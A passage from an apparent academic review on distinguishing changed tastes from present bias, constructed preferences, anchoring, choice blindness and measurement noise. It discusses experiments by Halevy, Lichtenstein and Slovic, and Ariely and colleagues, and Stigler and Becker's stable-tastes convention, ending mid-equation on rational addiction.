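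A long break might distinguish the person who discovered her taste for a coffee from the person who acquired it. Delaney and colleagues assume that people never forget a taste they have discovered. If that is right, and the acquired taste fades without use, then after six months without coffee the first person should return to the same one, while the second may not.

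## Changed values or present bias

A person can abandon a plan even though her values haven't changed since she made it. Suppose a woman can have 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31. On day 0 she plans to wait for the 110, but on day 30 she takes the 100. Her values may have changed during the month, so that she now cares less about tomorrow. Or she may always have given extra weight to immediate rewards, and the 100 became immediate only on day 30.

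The economist Robert Strotz analysed such conflicts in 1956. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) presents his result for a person who discounts a delay of a given length in the same way whenever she chooses. She will keep to her plans only if her discounting is exponential, meaning that each extra day of delay removes the same proportion of value. Under any other pattern, the relative weight she gives to two dates can shift as they come closer.

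### One reversal, several explanations

A common model of present bias is the quasi-hyperbolic rule, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968. A person who follows it values something t days away at b × d^t times what it would be worth to her today. Here d is an ordinary daily discount factor, and b is an extra factor below 1 that applies to everything in the future. (Economists usually write b as beta, but it has nothing to do with choice sensitivity.)

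If b is 0.7 and d is 1, the woman compares 77 with 70 on day 0, because both payments are in the future, and plans to take the 110. On day 30 the 100 is available immediately, so she compares 77 with 100 and takes the 100, using the same rule as on day 0.

A change in her patience explains the same two choices. Suppose she has no present bias, but her daily discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.85 during the month. At 0.95, a payment of 110 is worth 104.5 a day earlier, which is more than 100. At 0.85, it is worth 93.5. Any fall from above 100/110, or about 0.91, to below it would produce the reversal.

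To distinguish these two models, an observer asks her on day 30 to make a third choice, between 100 on day 60 and 110 on day 61.

| Question | b stays at 0.7 | Discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0: 100 on day 30, or 110 on day 31? | 110 | 110 |
| Day 30: 100 today, or 110 tomorrow? | 100 | 100 |
| Day 30: 100 on day 60, or 110 on day 61? | 110 | 100 |

The third answer does not settle the matter if the observer allows richer models. If she says 110, she may have no present bias at all. An unexpected bill could have made money on day 30 worth one and a half times as much to her as usual, so she preferred 100 that day to 110 the next. If she says 100, she may have been present-biased all along and also become less patient. With b at 0.7 throughout and d falling from 1 to 0.85, she gives the same three answers as someone who became less patient but was never present-biased.

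### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that a person's choices between dated payments may have.

- Stationarity: on any given date, her ranking of two payments depends on the amounts and the gap between them, but not on how far away they are.
- Time invariance: her ranking depends on how far away the payments are when she chooses, but not on the calendar date.
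- Time consistency: she ranks the same two dated payments the same way whenever she is asked.

To test the two models, an observer can ask her for the smallest payment she would accept to wait one more day. The table gives her answers under each model, and under a third in which she initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the observer will never make any later payment.

| Choice | b stays at 0.7 | Patience falls | Distrust, then trust |
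|---|---|---|---|
| x: on day 0, instead of 100 that day | 143 | 105 | 125 |
| y: on day 0, instead of 100 on day 30 | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| z: on day 30, instead of 100 that day | 143 | 118 | 100 |

Stationarity requires x = y, time invariance requires x = z, and time consistency requires y = z, so any two of these properties imply the third.

Many experiments measure people's choices on only a single date. In an example from the economist Richard Thaler, people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. This reversal violates stationarity, but it isn't a contradiction, because the two choices are different. It implies that people will abandon their plan to wait for two apples only on the further assumption of time invariance, which means that in a year they would choose between an apple that day and two the next as they do now.

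The distrustful woman shows how this inference can fail. On day 0 she wants 125 to give up 100 in her hand, but she will wait from day 30 to day 31 for almost nothing extra, because both payments carry the same risk. By day 30 the observer has brought the money and she trusts him, so she still doesn't mind waiting another day. She keeps to her plan, even though her answers on day 0 look like present bias. The woman whose patience falls abandons her plan, although her answers on day 0 show no reversal.

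### Halevy's experiment

Halevy measured all three amounts for first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students already attended weekly tutorials, so they could collect a later payment without an extra trip. In week 0, each student chose between $100 that day and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, then made the same choices between payments in week 4 and week 5. In week 4, the students chose again between $100 immediately and a payment in week 5. They knew from the start that a coin toss would decide whether their original or their new choices for those weeks counted. A few students in each tutorial were paid based on these choices, and the others based on similar choices with about a tenth of the money.

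Students might have repeated their old choices to hedge against the coin toss. In a second experiment, Halevy therefore paid for the repeated choices regardless of what students had chosen before, and did not tell them in advance what the second session would contain.

| Properties that a student's choices satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
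| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Time invariance only | 10% | 10% |
| Stationarity only | 21% | 20% |
| Time consistency only | 13% | 5% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

In the main experiment, 48% of the students were time consistent. If constant present bias were the main reason for the others' inconsistency, most of them should have satisfied only time invariance. Only 12 of these 61 students did, while twice as many satisfied only stationarity, the pattern expected if their patience had changed. Of the 12, 3 were biased towards the present and the rest away from it. Among all 61 inconsistent students, 37 were less patient in week 4 than they had planned to be and 24 were more patient, which is not significantly different from an even split.

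These shares depend on requiring exact equality. A present-biased student who made a one-dollar error on one list would probably have moved from "time invariance only" to "none", so the count of 3 may be too low. But when Halevy allowed differences of a dollar, the share of consistent students rose to 60%, and time invariance without stationarity was no more common than before.

Shortage of cash may explain part of the inconsistency. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate $100 on at least one of the two dates. Someone with a strong and constant present bias would have done so on both dates while being more patient about the distant payments. Only one student fit this pattern. Most of the others changed their choices from one date to the other, as they would if they were sometimes short of money.

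Some researchers object to using money at all, because people do not have to spend a payment on the day they receive it. Halevy discusses an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger in which people were inconsistent about when to work but not about when to be paid. He suspects that differences in the experiment's design explain the contrast. He also cites estimates that between 17% and 54% of people are less patient about the near future, although most of the studies did not measure all three properties (stationarity, time invariance and time consistency). Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring Hyperbolic Discounting*, later tested all three in a field experiment.

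### Changing tastes in records of spending

An observer usually has a record of what someone bought but not of what she had planned to buy. Economists in Strotz's tradition say that a person's tastes change if her later ranking of the remaining options differs from her earlier one. This definition counts present bias as changing tastes, even though the person's rule for discounting the future stays the same.

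Donaldson and Selden (1981), in *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes*, show that spending may not reveal a change in tastes. Suppose a woman has 240 to spend over three months, prices are constant, and the value of each month's spending is its logarithm. She gives the current month a weight of 1 and each later month a weight of 0.7, so she spends 100 in the first month and plans to spend 70 in each of the others. In the second month, she gives that month a weight of 1 and the last month 0.7, so she spends about 82 of the remaining 140 and leaves about 58.

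Another woman has constant weights of 1, 0.82 and 0.58. She plans to spend 100, 82 and 58, and does so. Because both women's values are logarithmic, the share of her money that each spends in a month does not depend on prices or on how much she has. The two women therefore buy the same amounts at any prices, so no record of their purchases can distinguish them.

An observer also can't tell from the record whether the present-biased woman was naive or sophisticated. A naive person expects to follow her plan, while a sophisticated person foresees her later choices and plans around them. With logarithmic values, both spend 100, 82 and 58. Donaldson and Selden conclude that an observer can't confirm or refute changing tastes from purchases without substantially restricting which preferences are possible.

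The two women do not match in every case. Selden and Wei show that, for a common family of non-logarithmic utility functions, the naive and sophisticated plans differ and no constant tastes reproduce both. But they warn that a utility function that fits a finite record of purchases need not be the person's own, since one more purchase might contradict it.

They also show that investments can reveal a naive person's original plan. Suppose the women save by buying bonds that mature in the month when they intend to spend the money. The naive one buys 70 shorter bonds and 70 longer ones, and later sells some of the longer ones. The woman with constant tastes buys 82 shorter bonds and 58 longer ones at the start and keeps them.

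Other work uses a person's choices among sets of options from which she will choose later. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The revealed preference theory of changing tastes*, give conditions on preferences over decision problems that identify Strotz's model of a person who plans around her later choices. Mihm and Ozbek (2019), in *On the identification of changing tastes*, identify how a person expects her tastes to change by assuming that her rankings respect some dominance relation even as they change. These choices reveal only the changes she anticipates.

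### Estimating present bias from sequences of decisions

The general ambiguity of dynamic discrete choice becomes worse if people may be present-biased. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) consider sophisticated people, who foresee their own present bias, and make the usual assumptions about shocks, beliefs and the reference action. They prove that for any present-bias parameter b and any discount factor, exactly one set of payoffs reproduces the observed choices. These payoffs may differ from period to period, so an analyst can always replace present bias with changing payoffs.

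Exclusion restrictions help here too, because each gives an equation in the present-bias factor b and the discount factor d, and two such equations generally leave a finite number of possible pairs. But Abbring and colleagues find that the product b × d can be estimated from choices much more precisely than either number alone. For example, tomorrow has a weight of 0.7 whether b is 0.7 and d is 1 or b is 1 and d is 0.7, but the day after has a weight of 0.7 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. Only consequences at least two periods away distinguish the two cases, and in simulations of a three-period model the separate estimates of b and d were imprecise even though the model was formally identified.

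Hanming Fang and Yang Wang had earlier claimed to identify present bias, including in people who only partly foresee it, and applied their model to women's decisions about mammograms. Abbring and colleagues say that later work by two of them showed Fang and Wang's main proof to be incorrect and incomplete.

In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Tsubota (2021) obtains unique values of b, d and the payoffs for a sophisticated person from how her choices vary as a final period approaches. Every pair of b and d fits if payoffs may change freely, so this method must restrict how they change. It can therefore measure present bias in someone whose values are stable, but it cannot show from her choices alone that her values are stable.

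### Paying to restrict later choices

Abbring and colleagues suggest that a person's willingness to limit her own later choices may be better evidence of present bias. On day 0, the woman whose b is 0.7 values the 110 at 77 and the 100 at 70. If she foresees that she will take the 100, she should be willing to pay up to 7 to make that impossible. If she is naive, she should pay nothing, because she expects to wait anyway.

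But someone who foresees that her patience will fall also has a reason to pay for commitment. With a discount factor of 0.95 on day 0, she values the 110 at 22.4 and the 100 at 21.5, so she should pay up to about 1. Demand for commitment therefore shows that a person expects her later choice to differ from the one she now wants, but not whether she expects a temptation or a change in her values.

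People can also accept a commitment for reasons unrelated to present bias. A saver may want an account that her relatives can't ask her to empty, or may want to please the person offering it. If the commitment is free, she may accept it by mistake. Refusal is just as ambiguous, because she may be time consistent, may not foresee her own behaviour, or may want to keep money available for emergencies.

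Reported demand for commitment varies widely. Halevy cites a study in which 35% of people chose pay schemes that bound them, and another in which 11% took up savings accounts designed to help them stop smoking. In a third study, by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 28% of people showed present bias in hypothetical questions, which was correlated with taking up a commitment savings account. The correlation suggests that self-control was part of the reason for taking the account. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also seen the same people abandon their plans.

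### Inferring preferences and bias together

Machine-learning researchers can include present bias in their model of how a person plans, instead of treating it as noise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward n steps away by 1 + kn. If k is 1 and each step is a day, the modelled person prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow, but prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days.

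The simulated agents walk through a small grid to find lunch. Suppose a donut is worth 5 immediately, while a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 2 immediately and another 6 one step later. With k equal to 1, an agent four steps from the donut shop and five from the café gives the donut a discounted value of 1 and the café meal about 1.2. At the door of the donut shop, one step from the café, the values are 5 for the donut and 3 for the café meal. A naive agent sets off for the café but ends up eating a donut. A sophisticated agent may take a longer route that avoids the shop.

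The observer considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount strength, noise and agent type (naive, sophisticated or non-discounting). Evans and colleagues give each component a uniform prior over a limited range and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination given the observed walks.

In one test, an agent ate donuts on two walks and took a detour to the café on a third. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the majority was too small to rule out an even split.

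A change in tastes alone does not explain the detour. Someone who had come to want the café that day would have taken the short route past the donut shop. But a false belief could explain the detour. Some people who were shown a similar walk thought the walker was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. When people knew nothing about a walker's tastes or beliefs, both they and the model favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation as explanations, partly because temptation requires utilities within a narrow range.

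The method avoids the theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann by allowing only a few kinds of planner. It also assumes that the utilities stay constant across the three walks, so it cannot detect a change in values. Its answer also depends on the priors. The probability that the agent prefers the café rises above 0.59 if the observer thinks large random errors are less likely. Evans and colleagues judge the results against people's intuitions, and say that future work should find another standard.

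### Whose ranking is the mistake?

Observers who agree that present bias caused the woman to take the 100 could still disagree about what she wanted. Evans and colleagues treat undiscounted utility as the person's preference, so taking the 100 is an error. They have in mind people such as a smoker who wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer could instead put b into her reward function and conclude that she cares more about the present, whichever day that is. A biased planner with a reward function that omits b produces the same policy as an accurate planner whose reward function on each date includes it.

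The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. If he is right, preferring 100 today to 110 tomorrow, while preferring 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30, need not be a mistake. A conflict between the rankings held on day 0 and day 30 would be more troubling, but requiring them to agree does not determine which one should change. Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, find a similar gap in decisions made for a society. If its members add up discounted well-being, their choices cannot be used to decide whether the society's preferences should be time consistent or time invariant.

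A helper who can make the woman wait has to decide which of her rankings to follow. Waiting leaves her 7 better off by her day 0 ranking but 23 worse off by her day 30 ranking. The helper might favour the earlier ranking because she made it when neither payment was immediate and, unless an unexpected bill has arrived, she has learned nothing since that would justify changing it. The helper might favour the later one because she is the person who now has to wait. If an unexpected bill caused her reversal, she also knows something that she did not know on day 0. If her patience has fallen instead, a helper who enforces the original plan is overriding values that she now holds.

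## Preferences that are constructed when asked

The explanations so far assume that a person has preferences before anyone asks about them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, among others, have argued that people often have no ready-made preference. They work one out when asked, using the form of the question, the options in front of them and what they remember saying before. A person may therefore give different answers because the occasions differed, even if the person has not changed.

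### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose one bet from each of several pairs. Each pair contained a safer bet and a long shot with a bigger prize. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. They knew nobody would play the bets for real.

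A student who values the bets the same way in both tasks should put the higher price on the bet she chose. But 127 students (73%) priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. The table shows the shares of all answers.

| | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

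Carelessness does not explain these numbers. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which each student prefers the same bet in both tasks but sometimes gives the wrong answer, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet. To fit the table, p × (1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it cannot exceed 0.25. The model comes closest when p = 0.5, but then the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, and one was almost 14 times as common as the other. The students were not indifferent either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

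Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this. People chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one. The size of the loss had no such effect on prices. A larger prize raised the price of the long shot without making people more likely to choose it.

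People still reversed their preferences when they played for real money. In a third experiment, 14 students answered every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. Six reversed whenever they could, and five did so sometimes. An experimenter then told these eleven that their answers were inconsistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after he explained how he could drain their points by trading the bets back and forth with them. Two refused to change anything. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report that they later found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

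An observer who records a person's choice between two bets in one month and the prices she puts on them in the next could report a change of taste that never happened. He can avoid this error by using the same method both times, but he still won't know which bet she prefers. If her choice and her prices rank the bets differently, at most one of the two methods reveals a ranking she already had. A defender of stored preferences can say that choices reveal this ranking and pricing distorts it, which amounts to saying that she uses a different planner, or way of turning preferences into behaviour, for each task.

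### Anchored prices

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a bottle of wine. Each student wrote down the last two digits of her social security number as a price in dollars, said whether she would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most she would pay for it. Some of these answers led to real purchases, under rules that made it best to answer honestly.

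The digits should have been irrelevant, but students with high numbers offered more for every product. The fifth of students with the lowest numbers offered an average of $16 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the highest offered $56. The students' rankings of the products varied much less than their prices, with more than 95% valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

In other experiments, students heard an unpleasant sound and then decided how much money they would need to hear it again. Before the students named a price, the researchers asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The first group then asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60, and the gap did not close over nine rounds. Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds, in similar proportions. An economist who saw only one group would find an orderly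 relation between length and price, and might take it as evidence of a settled dislike of the sound.

Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. The first price people name is partly arbitrary, and they keep later prices consistent with it. In one experiment, students who had just priced a shorter sound asked to be paid $5.56 to hear a 300-second one, while those who had just priced a longer sound asked for $3.65. In another, the first of three suggested prices influenced the final answer more than the most recent one did.

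Later results are mixed. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, ran a similar experiment with computer-generated random numbers and found almost no relation between the numbers and the prices. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, found a relation, but a weaker one than in the original experiment. The table compares the average amounts that people offered for a wireless keyboard.

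| Anchor | Ariely and colleagues | Fudenberg and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $16 | $31 | $37 |
| Second fifth | $27 | $33 | $31 |
| Middle fifth | $29 | $32 | $48 |
| Fourth fifth | $35 | $33 | $50 |
| Highest fifth | $56 | $28 | $48 |

Yoon and colleagues varied the source of the number, how they recruited students and the stated purpose of the exercise, but none of these explained the disagreement. Anchors may matter less when most of them are far above what people would consider paying, which may explain part of it. Someone who would never spend more than $20 on chocolates may treat both $25 and $75 as too much. Across 30 products in five studies, the average correlation between anchor and price was 0.27, and each extra dollar in the anchor added about 23 cents to the price.

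Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and also found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early experiments. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis that also covers other kinds of judgment, reports a large effect overall but a smaller one, or none, when the anchor is a random number. Incentives seem to weaken anchoring in the broader review but to make no clear difference in the economic one.

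Anchors probably affect prices, but by less than the original experiment suggested. The effect is still large enough to matter to someone looking for drift. If the average effect of 23 cents per dollar applied to a shopper, an anchor $52 higher on the second occasion would raise her price by about $12.

### A moving preference or a fixed rule

Suppose an observer asks a woman each month how much she would pay for a keyboard. If she has a stored preference that moves, her answer y at date t is

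y_t = V_t + e_t, with V_{t+1} = V_t + d_t

Here V_t is the value she places on the keyboard, d_t is how much that value drifts, and e_t is an error in reporting it.

If she constructs each answer, she may instead follow a rule such as

y_t = k + a × c_t + m × y_{t−1} + e_t

In this rule, c_t is the context, here a price she happens to hear just before answering, and y_{t−1} is her previous answer as she remembers it. The numbers k, a and m are constants. In this example they are 10, 0.25 and 0.5, the errors are zero, and she said $30 in December.

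| Month | Price she hears first | Answer from the fixed rule | Stored value that gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $20 | $30 | $30 |
| February | $68 | $42 | $42 |
| March | $44 | $42 | $42 |
| April | $20 | $36 | $36 |

An observer who saw only her answers might conclude that she came to like the keyboard more in February and that her liking partly faded in April. If she constructs her answers, though, she used the same rule throughout. Her answer stayed at $42 in March, although the price she heard had fallen, because she remembered what she had said in February.

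This match does not depend on the numbers chosen. Any series of answers fits the first model if V_t equals the answer at each date. It also fits the second if the context at each date was

c_t = (y_t − k − m × y_{t−1}) / a

An observer therefore can't tell the two models apart without a record of the contexts or any limit on what they could have been. Asking repeatedly doesn't help if the contexts vary at random. The rule then produces answers that fluctuate around an average, with half of each month's deviation carrying over to the next. A taste that drifts at random but returns halfway to a resting point every month produces exactly the same pattern.

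An observer who knows something about the contexts can distinguish the models. If the price she hears is always between $0 and $100, then after an answer of $30 the rule allows only answers between $25 and $50, so an answer of $80 would refute it. If she hears the same price and remembers the same previous answer on two occasions, the rule predicts the same answer both times, whereas a stored preference could have changed in between. But the context may also include her mood or the other products on the page, and an observer can't record everything that might have influenced her.

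The form of a question is easier to record and can greatly affect the answers. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, describe a survey about what people consider most important, in which 61.5% picked a certain answer from a list but only 4.6% gave a similar answer in their own words. A polling company that switched from the list to the open question would seem to record a collapse in support for that answer. The gap doesn't prove that people had no stored priorities, because they may have had the same priorities all along and not thought of that answer without the list.

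If people have only a rule for constructing answers, a change in their values would have to mean a change in that rule, such as a rise in k. It would then be unclear what an AI system trained to leave people's preferences alone is supposed to protect.

### Whether choosing changes what people like

In the construction model, what a person remembers saying affects what she says next. For decades, the main evidence that choices affect later answers came from the free-choice paradigm, an experiment Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The second time, they usually rate the chosen object higher than the rejected one. Researchers have reported this gap in adults, young children, people with amnesia and capuchin monkeys, and have taken it to mean that choosing an object makes people like it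 more.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued that the gap between people's ratings of the objects they chose and those they rejected can widen after the choice even if nobody's preferences change. A rating is a noisy measure of how much someone likes an object, and the person's choice adds information that the first rating missed.

Suppose each object is worth either 5 or 7 to a woman, with equal probability, and each of her ratings is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low. She rates two objects 6. Each could be a 5 she overrated or a 7 she underrated, which gives four equally likely cases. She then picks the one she likes more, or either one if she likes them equally.

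| True values of the two objects | Value of the one she picks | Value of the one she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 and 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 and 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 6.5 | 5.5 |

On average, her second ratings will be 6.5 for the chosen object and 5.5 for the rejected one, a spread of 1 even though what she likes has not changed. The spread would be just as large if she made both sets of ratings before choosing, when the choice could not have caused it. A study therefore has to subtract the spread found when both sets of ratings come first before it attributes any of the rest to choosing.

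As Johansson and colleagues explain, many of the original studies made the problem worse by excluding people whose choices contradicted their first ratings. Brehm excluded 21% of his participants. This removed people with a weak preference for their higher-rated object from the group that made a choice, but not from the comparison group, which rated the objects twice without choosing.

The criticism shows that these experiments can't measure the effect of choosing, but the effect could still be real. Tali Sharot and colleagues tested for it in 2010. People rated holiday destinations and then chose between two that they believed were flashing on a screen too briefly to see. The screen actually showed only meaningless strings of letters. The researchers then told people which destination they had "chosen", and people rated it higher than before, though they did not rate the other one lower.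 The noise that Chen and Risen describe can't produce this result, because the choice had nothing to do with what people liked.

### Choice blindness

Johansson and colleagues study what happens when people have a false belief about an earlier choice. In their basic experiment, a person picks the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then hands her the photograph and asks why she chose it, but on some trials uses a card trick to hand her the one she rejected. People miss most of these swaps and often explain the choice they didn't make by pointing to something only the rejected face has, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. In a supermarket, shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps between two jams or two teas, and fewer than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

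The false feedback affected later choices. When people saw the same pairs of faces again, they repeated their original choice 93% of the time if there had been no swap, and 56% of the time if there had. They also tended to rate the face they had been handed above the one they had picked.

In another experiment, shortly before the 2010 Swedish election, researchers asked people in the street how they intended to vote and whether they agreed with 12 political statements. They secretly replaced the answers with ones that favoured the opposing coalition, then asked people to justify some of them. People noticed only 20% of the altered answers. Straight after this, the researchers asked again about voting intentions. 10% had switched to the other side, and 22% had gone from a clear intention to being undecided. The result doesn't show how anyone later voted.

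Several of these results were unpublished when Johansson and colleagues described them. If they hold up, they count against any model in which a stored preference changes independently of what people think they have chosen. But they are compatible with a stored preference that people are unsure about. Someone who doesn't know exactly which face she prefers can reasonably treat the photograph in her hand as evidence of her preference. She is then learning about an unchanged taste, as people do when they try new things, but from false evidence. Johansson and colleagues also attribute the effect to people's belief that they preferred one option.

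### Discovered preferences

The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people do have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. On this view, reversals and anchoring are mistakes that should become rarer with experience.

Delaney and colleagues collect some evidence for this. The Allais paradox is a pattern of choices between gambles that contradicts expected-utility theory. People show it just as often when they merely repeat the choices, but less often when they also see how the gambles turn out. The gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up often shrinks with repetition too. In other experiments, the researchers decide in advance how much money a good is worth to each participant, and people's bids converge towards that amount. This is good evidence that people learn how to bid, but they don't have to discover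 what they like, because the researchers have told them what the good is worth.

Plott's view and coherent arbitrariness both predict that people's answers will settle down, but they differ on where. If people are discovering a preference, those who began with different anchors should end up with similar prices. Ariely and colleagues tested this with an auction in which students bid against one another to be paid for listening to the unpleasant sound. Within each group the bids moved closer together, as they would if the group were discovering what the sound was worth. But groups that had begun with an anchor of $1 did not converge with groups that had begun with 10 cents. Members of the $1 groups earned an average of 59 cents per sound, compared with 8 cents in the 10-cent groups.

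Results from nine rounds with an unfamiliar noise may not apply to someone who has bought coffee for twenty years. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) reports that most researchers take a middle position, in which people construct their preferences when they are new to a kind of choice. But experience isn't the only thing that matters. Business students had presumably bought wine and chocolates before, and the anchors still affected what they offered for them. Gambles seem to be an exception to anchoring, since Fudenberg and colleagues found none in the prices people set for simple lotteries. People do, however, reverse their preferences between such bets when asked to price them instead of choosing between them.

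The evidence on stability over longer periods is mixed. Delaney and colleagues cite some studies in which preferences were fairly stable or varied predictably with people's circumstances. They also cite research in developing countries that found very little stability in people's behaviour in experiments over several years, though survey reports of their own social preferences were steadier. The researchers attributed the instability to the experimental measures rather than to changes in preferences. Stable answers are also ambiguous, because a person who constructs every answer by the same rule will keep giving the same answer as long as the question and her circumstances stay the same.

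## The economists' convention that tastes are stable

Many economists avoid asking whether someone's tastes have changed by assuming that tastes never change. The best-known defence of this practice is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), which proposed treating tastes as constant over time and much the same for everyone, and explaining differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and accumulated skill. Stigler and Becker did not claim that anyone could prove the assumption directly. They favoured it because it makes economists keep looking for the cause of a change in behaviour that they might otherwise attribute to tastes. They wanted economists to judge the two approaches by their results.

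### Skill instead of taste

In ordinary consumer theory, people value the things they buy. In Stigler and Becker's version, households value final goods, written Z, which they produce from purchases x, their own time t and a stock S of consumption capital, meaning skill and experience built up by past consumption:

Z = f(x, t, S)

A household wants the enjoyment of music, for example, rather than the concert ticket. Its utility is a fixed function of such final goods. Nobody sells them, but each has a "shadow price", the household's cost of producing one more unit.

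The economist Alfred Marshall wrote that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to be. Stigler and Becker reply that he instead gets better at enjoying it. Suppose a woman's appreciation of music is M = S × t, where S is her skill at enjoying it and t is her weekly hours of listening. Her utility is 4√M + Z, where Z is her remaining hours. An extra hour of listening adds about 2√(S/t) to her utility through M and subtracts 1 through Z, so she listens for 4S hours.

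| Skill S | Hours needed per unit of appreciation | Hours of listening | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 16 |

She doubles her listening although her utility function stays the same. In this example, she ignores the future. Stigler and Becker also subtract from today's cost the time that today's practice will save later, which gives young people an additional reason to listen.

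Practice may not increase listening, because a skilled listener can get the same enjoyment in less time. If the woman's utility were Z − 16/M, her demand for appreciation would respond less to the time it takes. As S rose from 1 to 2, her appreciation would rise from 4 to 5.7, but her listening would fall from 4 hours to 2.8.

Stigler and Becker explain harmful addiction by reversing the effect of experience. Using heroin reduces a person's capacity for euphoria, and the user takes more because each dose has less effect. With the same function, but doses in place of hours, a fall in S from 1 to 0.25 raises use from 4 doses to 8 and lowers euphoria from 4 to 2.

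Stigler and Becker treat other apparent changes in taste in the same way. They argue that older people adapt less to new surroundings because they have fewer years to benefit from new skills. They also argue that advertising changes what people believe, rightly or wrongly, they will get from a product, whereas the economist John Kenneth Galbraith held that it creates new wants.

### Two descriptions of the same demand

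If we substitute S × t for M, the listener's utility becomes 4√S × √t + Z. The weight she puts on music rises from 4 to 4.9 to 5.7 if we define her tastes over hours of listening, but only her skill changes if we define them over appreciation. Both descriptions predict the same listening, whatever an hour of it costs her. Stigler and Becker restate their analysis in terms of hours, saying that exposure to music raises the marginal utility of time spent on it.

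If a utility function over purchases shifts with a variable S, we can always make S another argument of a single function that never shifts, much as Carroll and colleagues replaced changing rewards with a static reward over histories. S could even be the date, which would make everyone's tastes constant by definition.

An observer could count the good clips the viewer of the video service opened to check whether she had become better at finding them. Nobody can count units of musical appreciation, so we know the listener's skill only from the choices it is meant to explain. In Mises Daily in 2001, Gene Callahan objected that Stigler and Becker had ruled out changes in taste by definition when they modelled them as changes in consumption capital.

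Stigler and Becker defend the convention by arguing that tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom". A change in tastes could explain any behaviour, whereas explanations based on prices and incomes must obey constraints such as the law of demand, by which people buy less of something when its price rises.

But an economist can adjust unmeasured capital to fit behaviour as freely as unmeasured taste. If the woman listens for 4, 8, 3 and 10 hours in successive weeks, skill levels of 1, 2, 0.75 and 2.5 fit perfectly. To rule anything out, the economist has to specify how the skill level S changes. Suppose S grows with listening and loses at most a tenth of its value each week. The fall from 2 to 0.75 would then refute the account. It would also refute the claim that her taste for music followed the same rule, because the rule for S makes the account testable whether S is called skill or taste.

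### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988) supplied such a rule in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. Utility at each moment is a fixed function u(y, c, S) of ordinary goods y, an addictive good c and the stock S left by past consumption of c. The stock grows with consumption and decays at a rate δ. Becker and Murphy assumed that people know this and plan for it.

In this model, a good is addictive for a person if consuming more now leads them to consume more later. Leaving aside effects on earnings, the condition is

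(σ + 2δ) × u_cS > −u_SS

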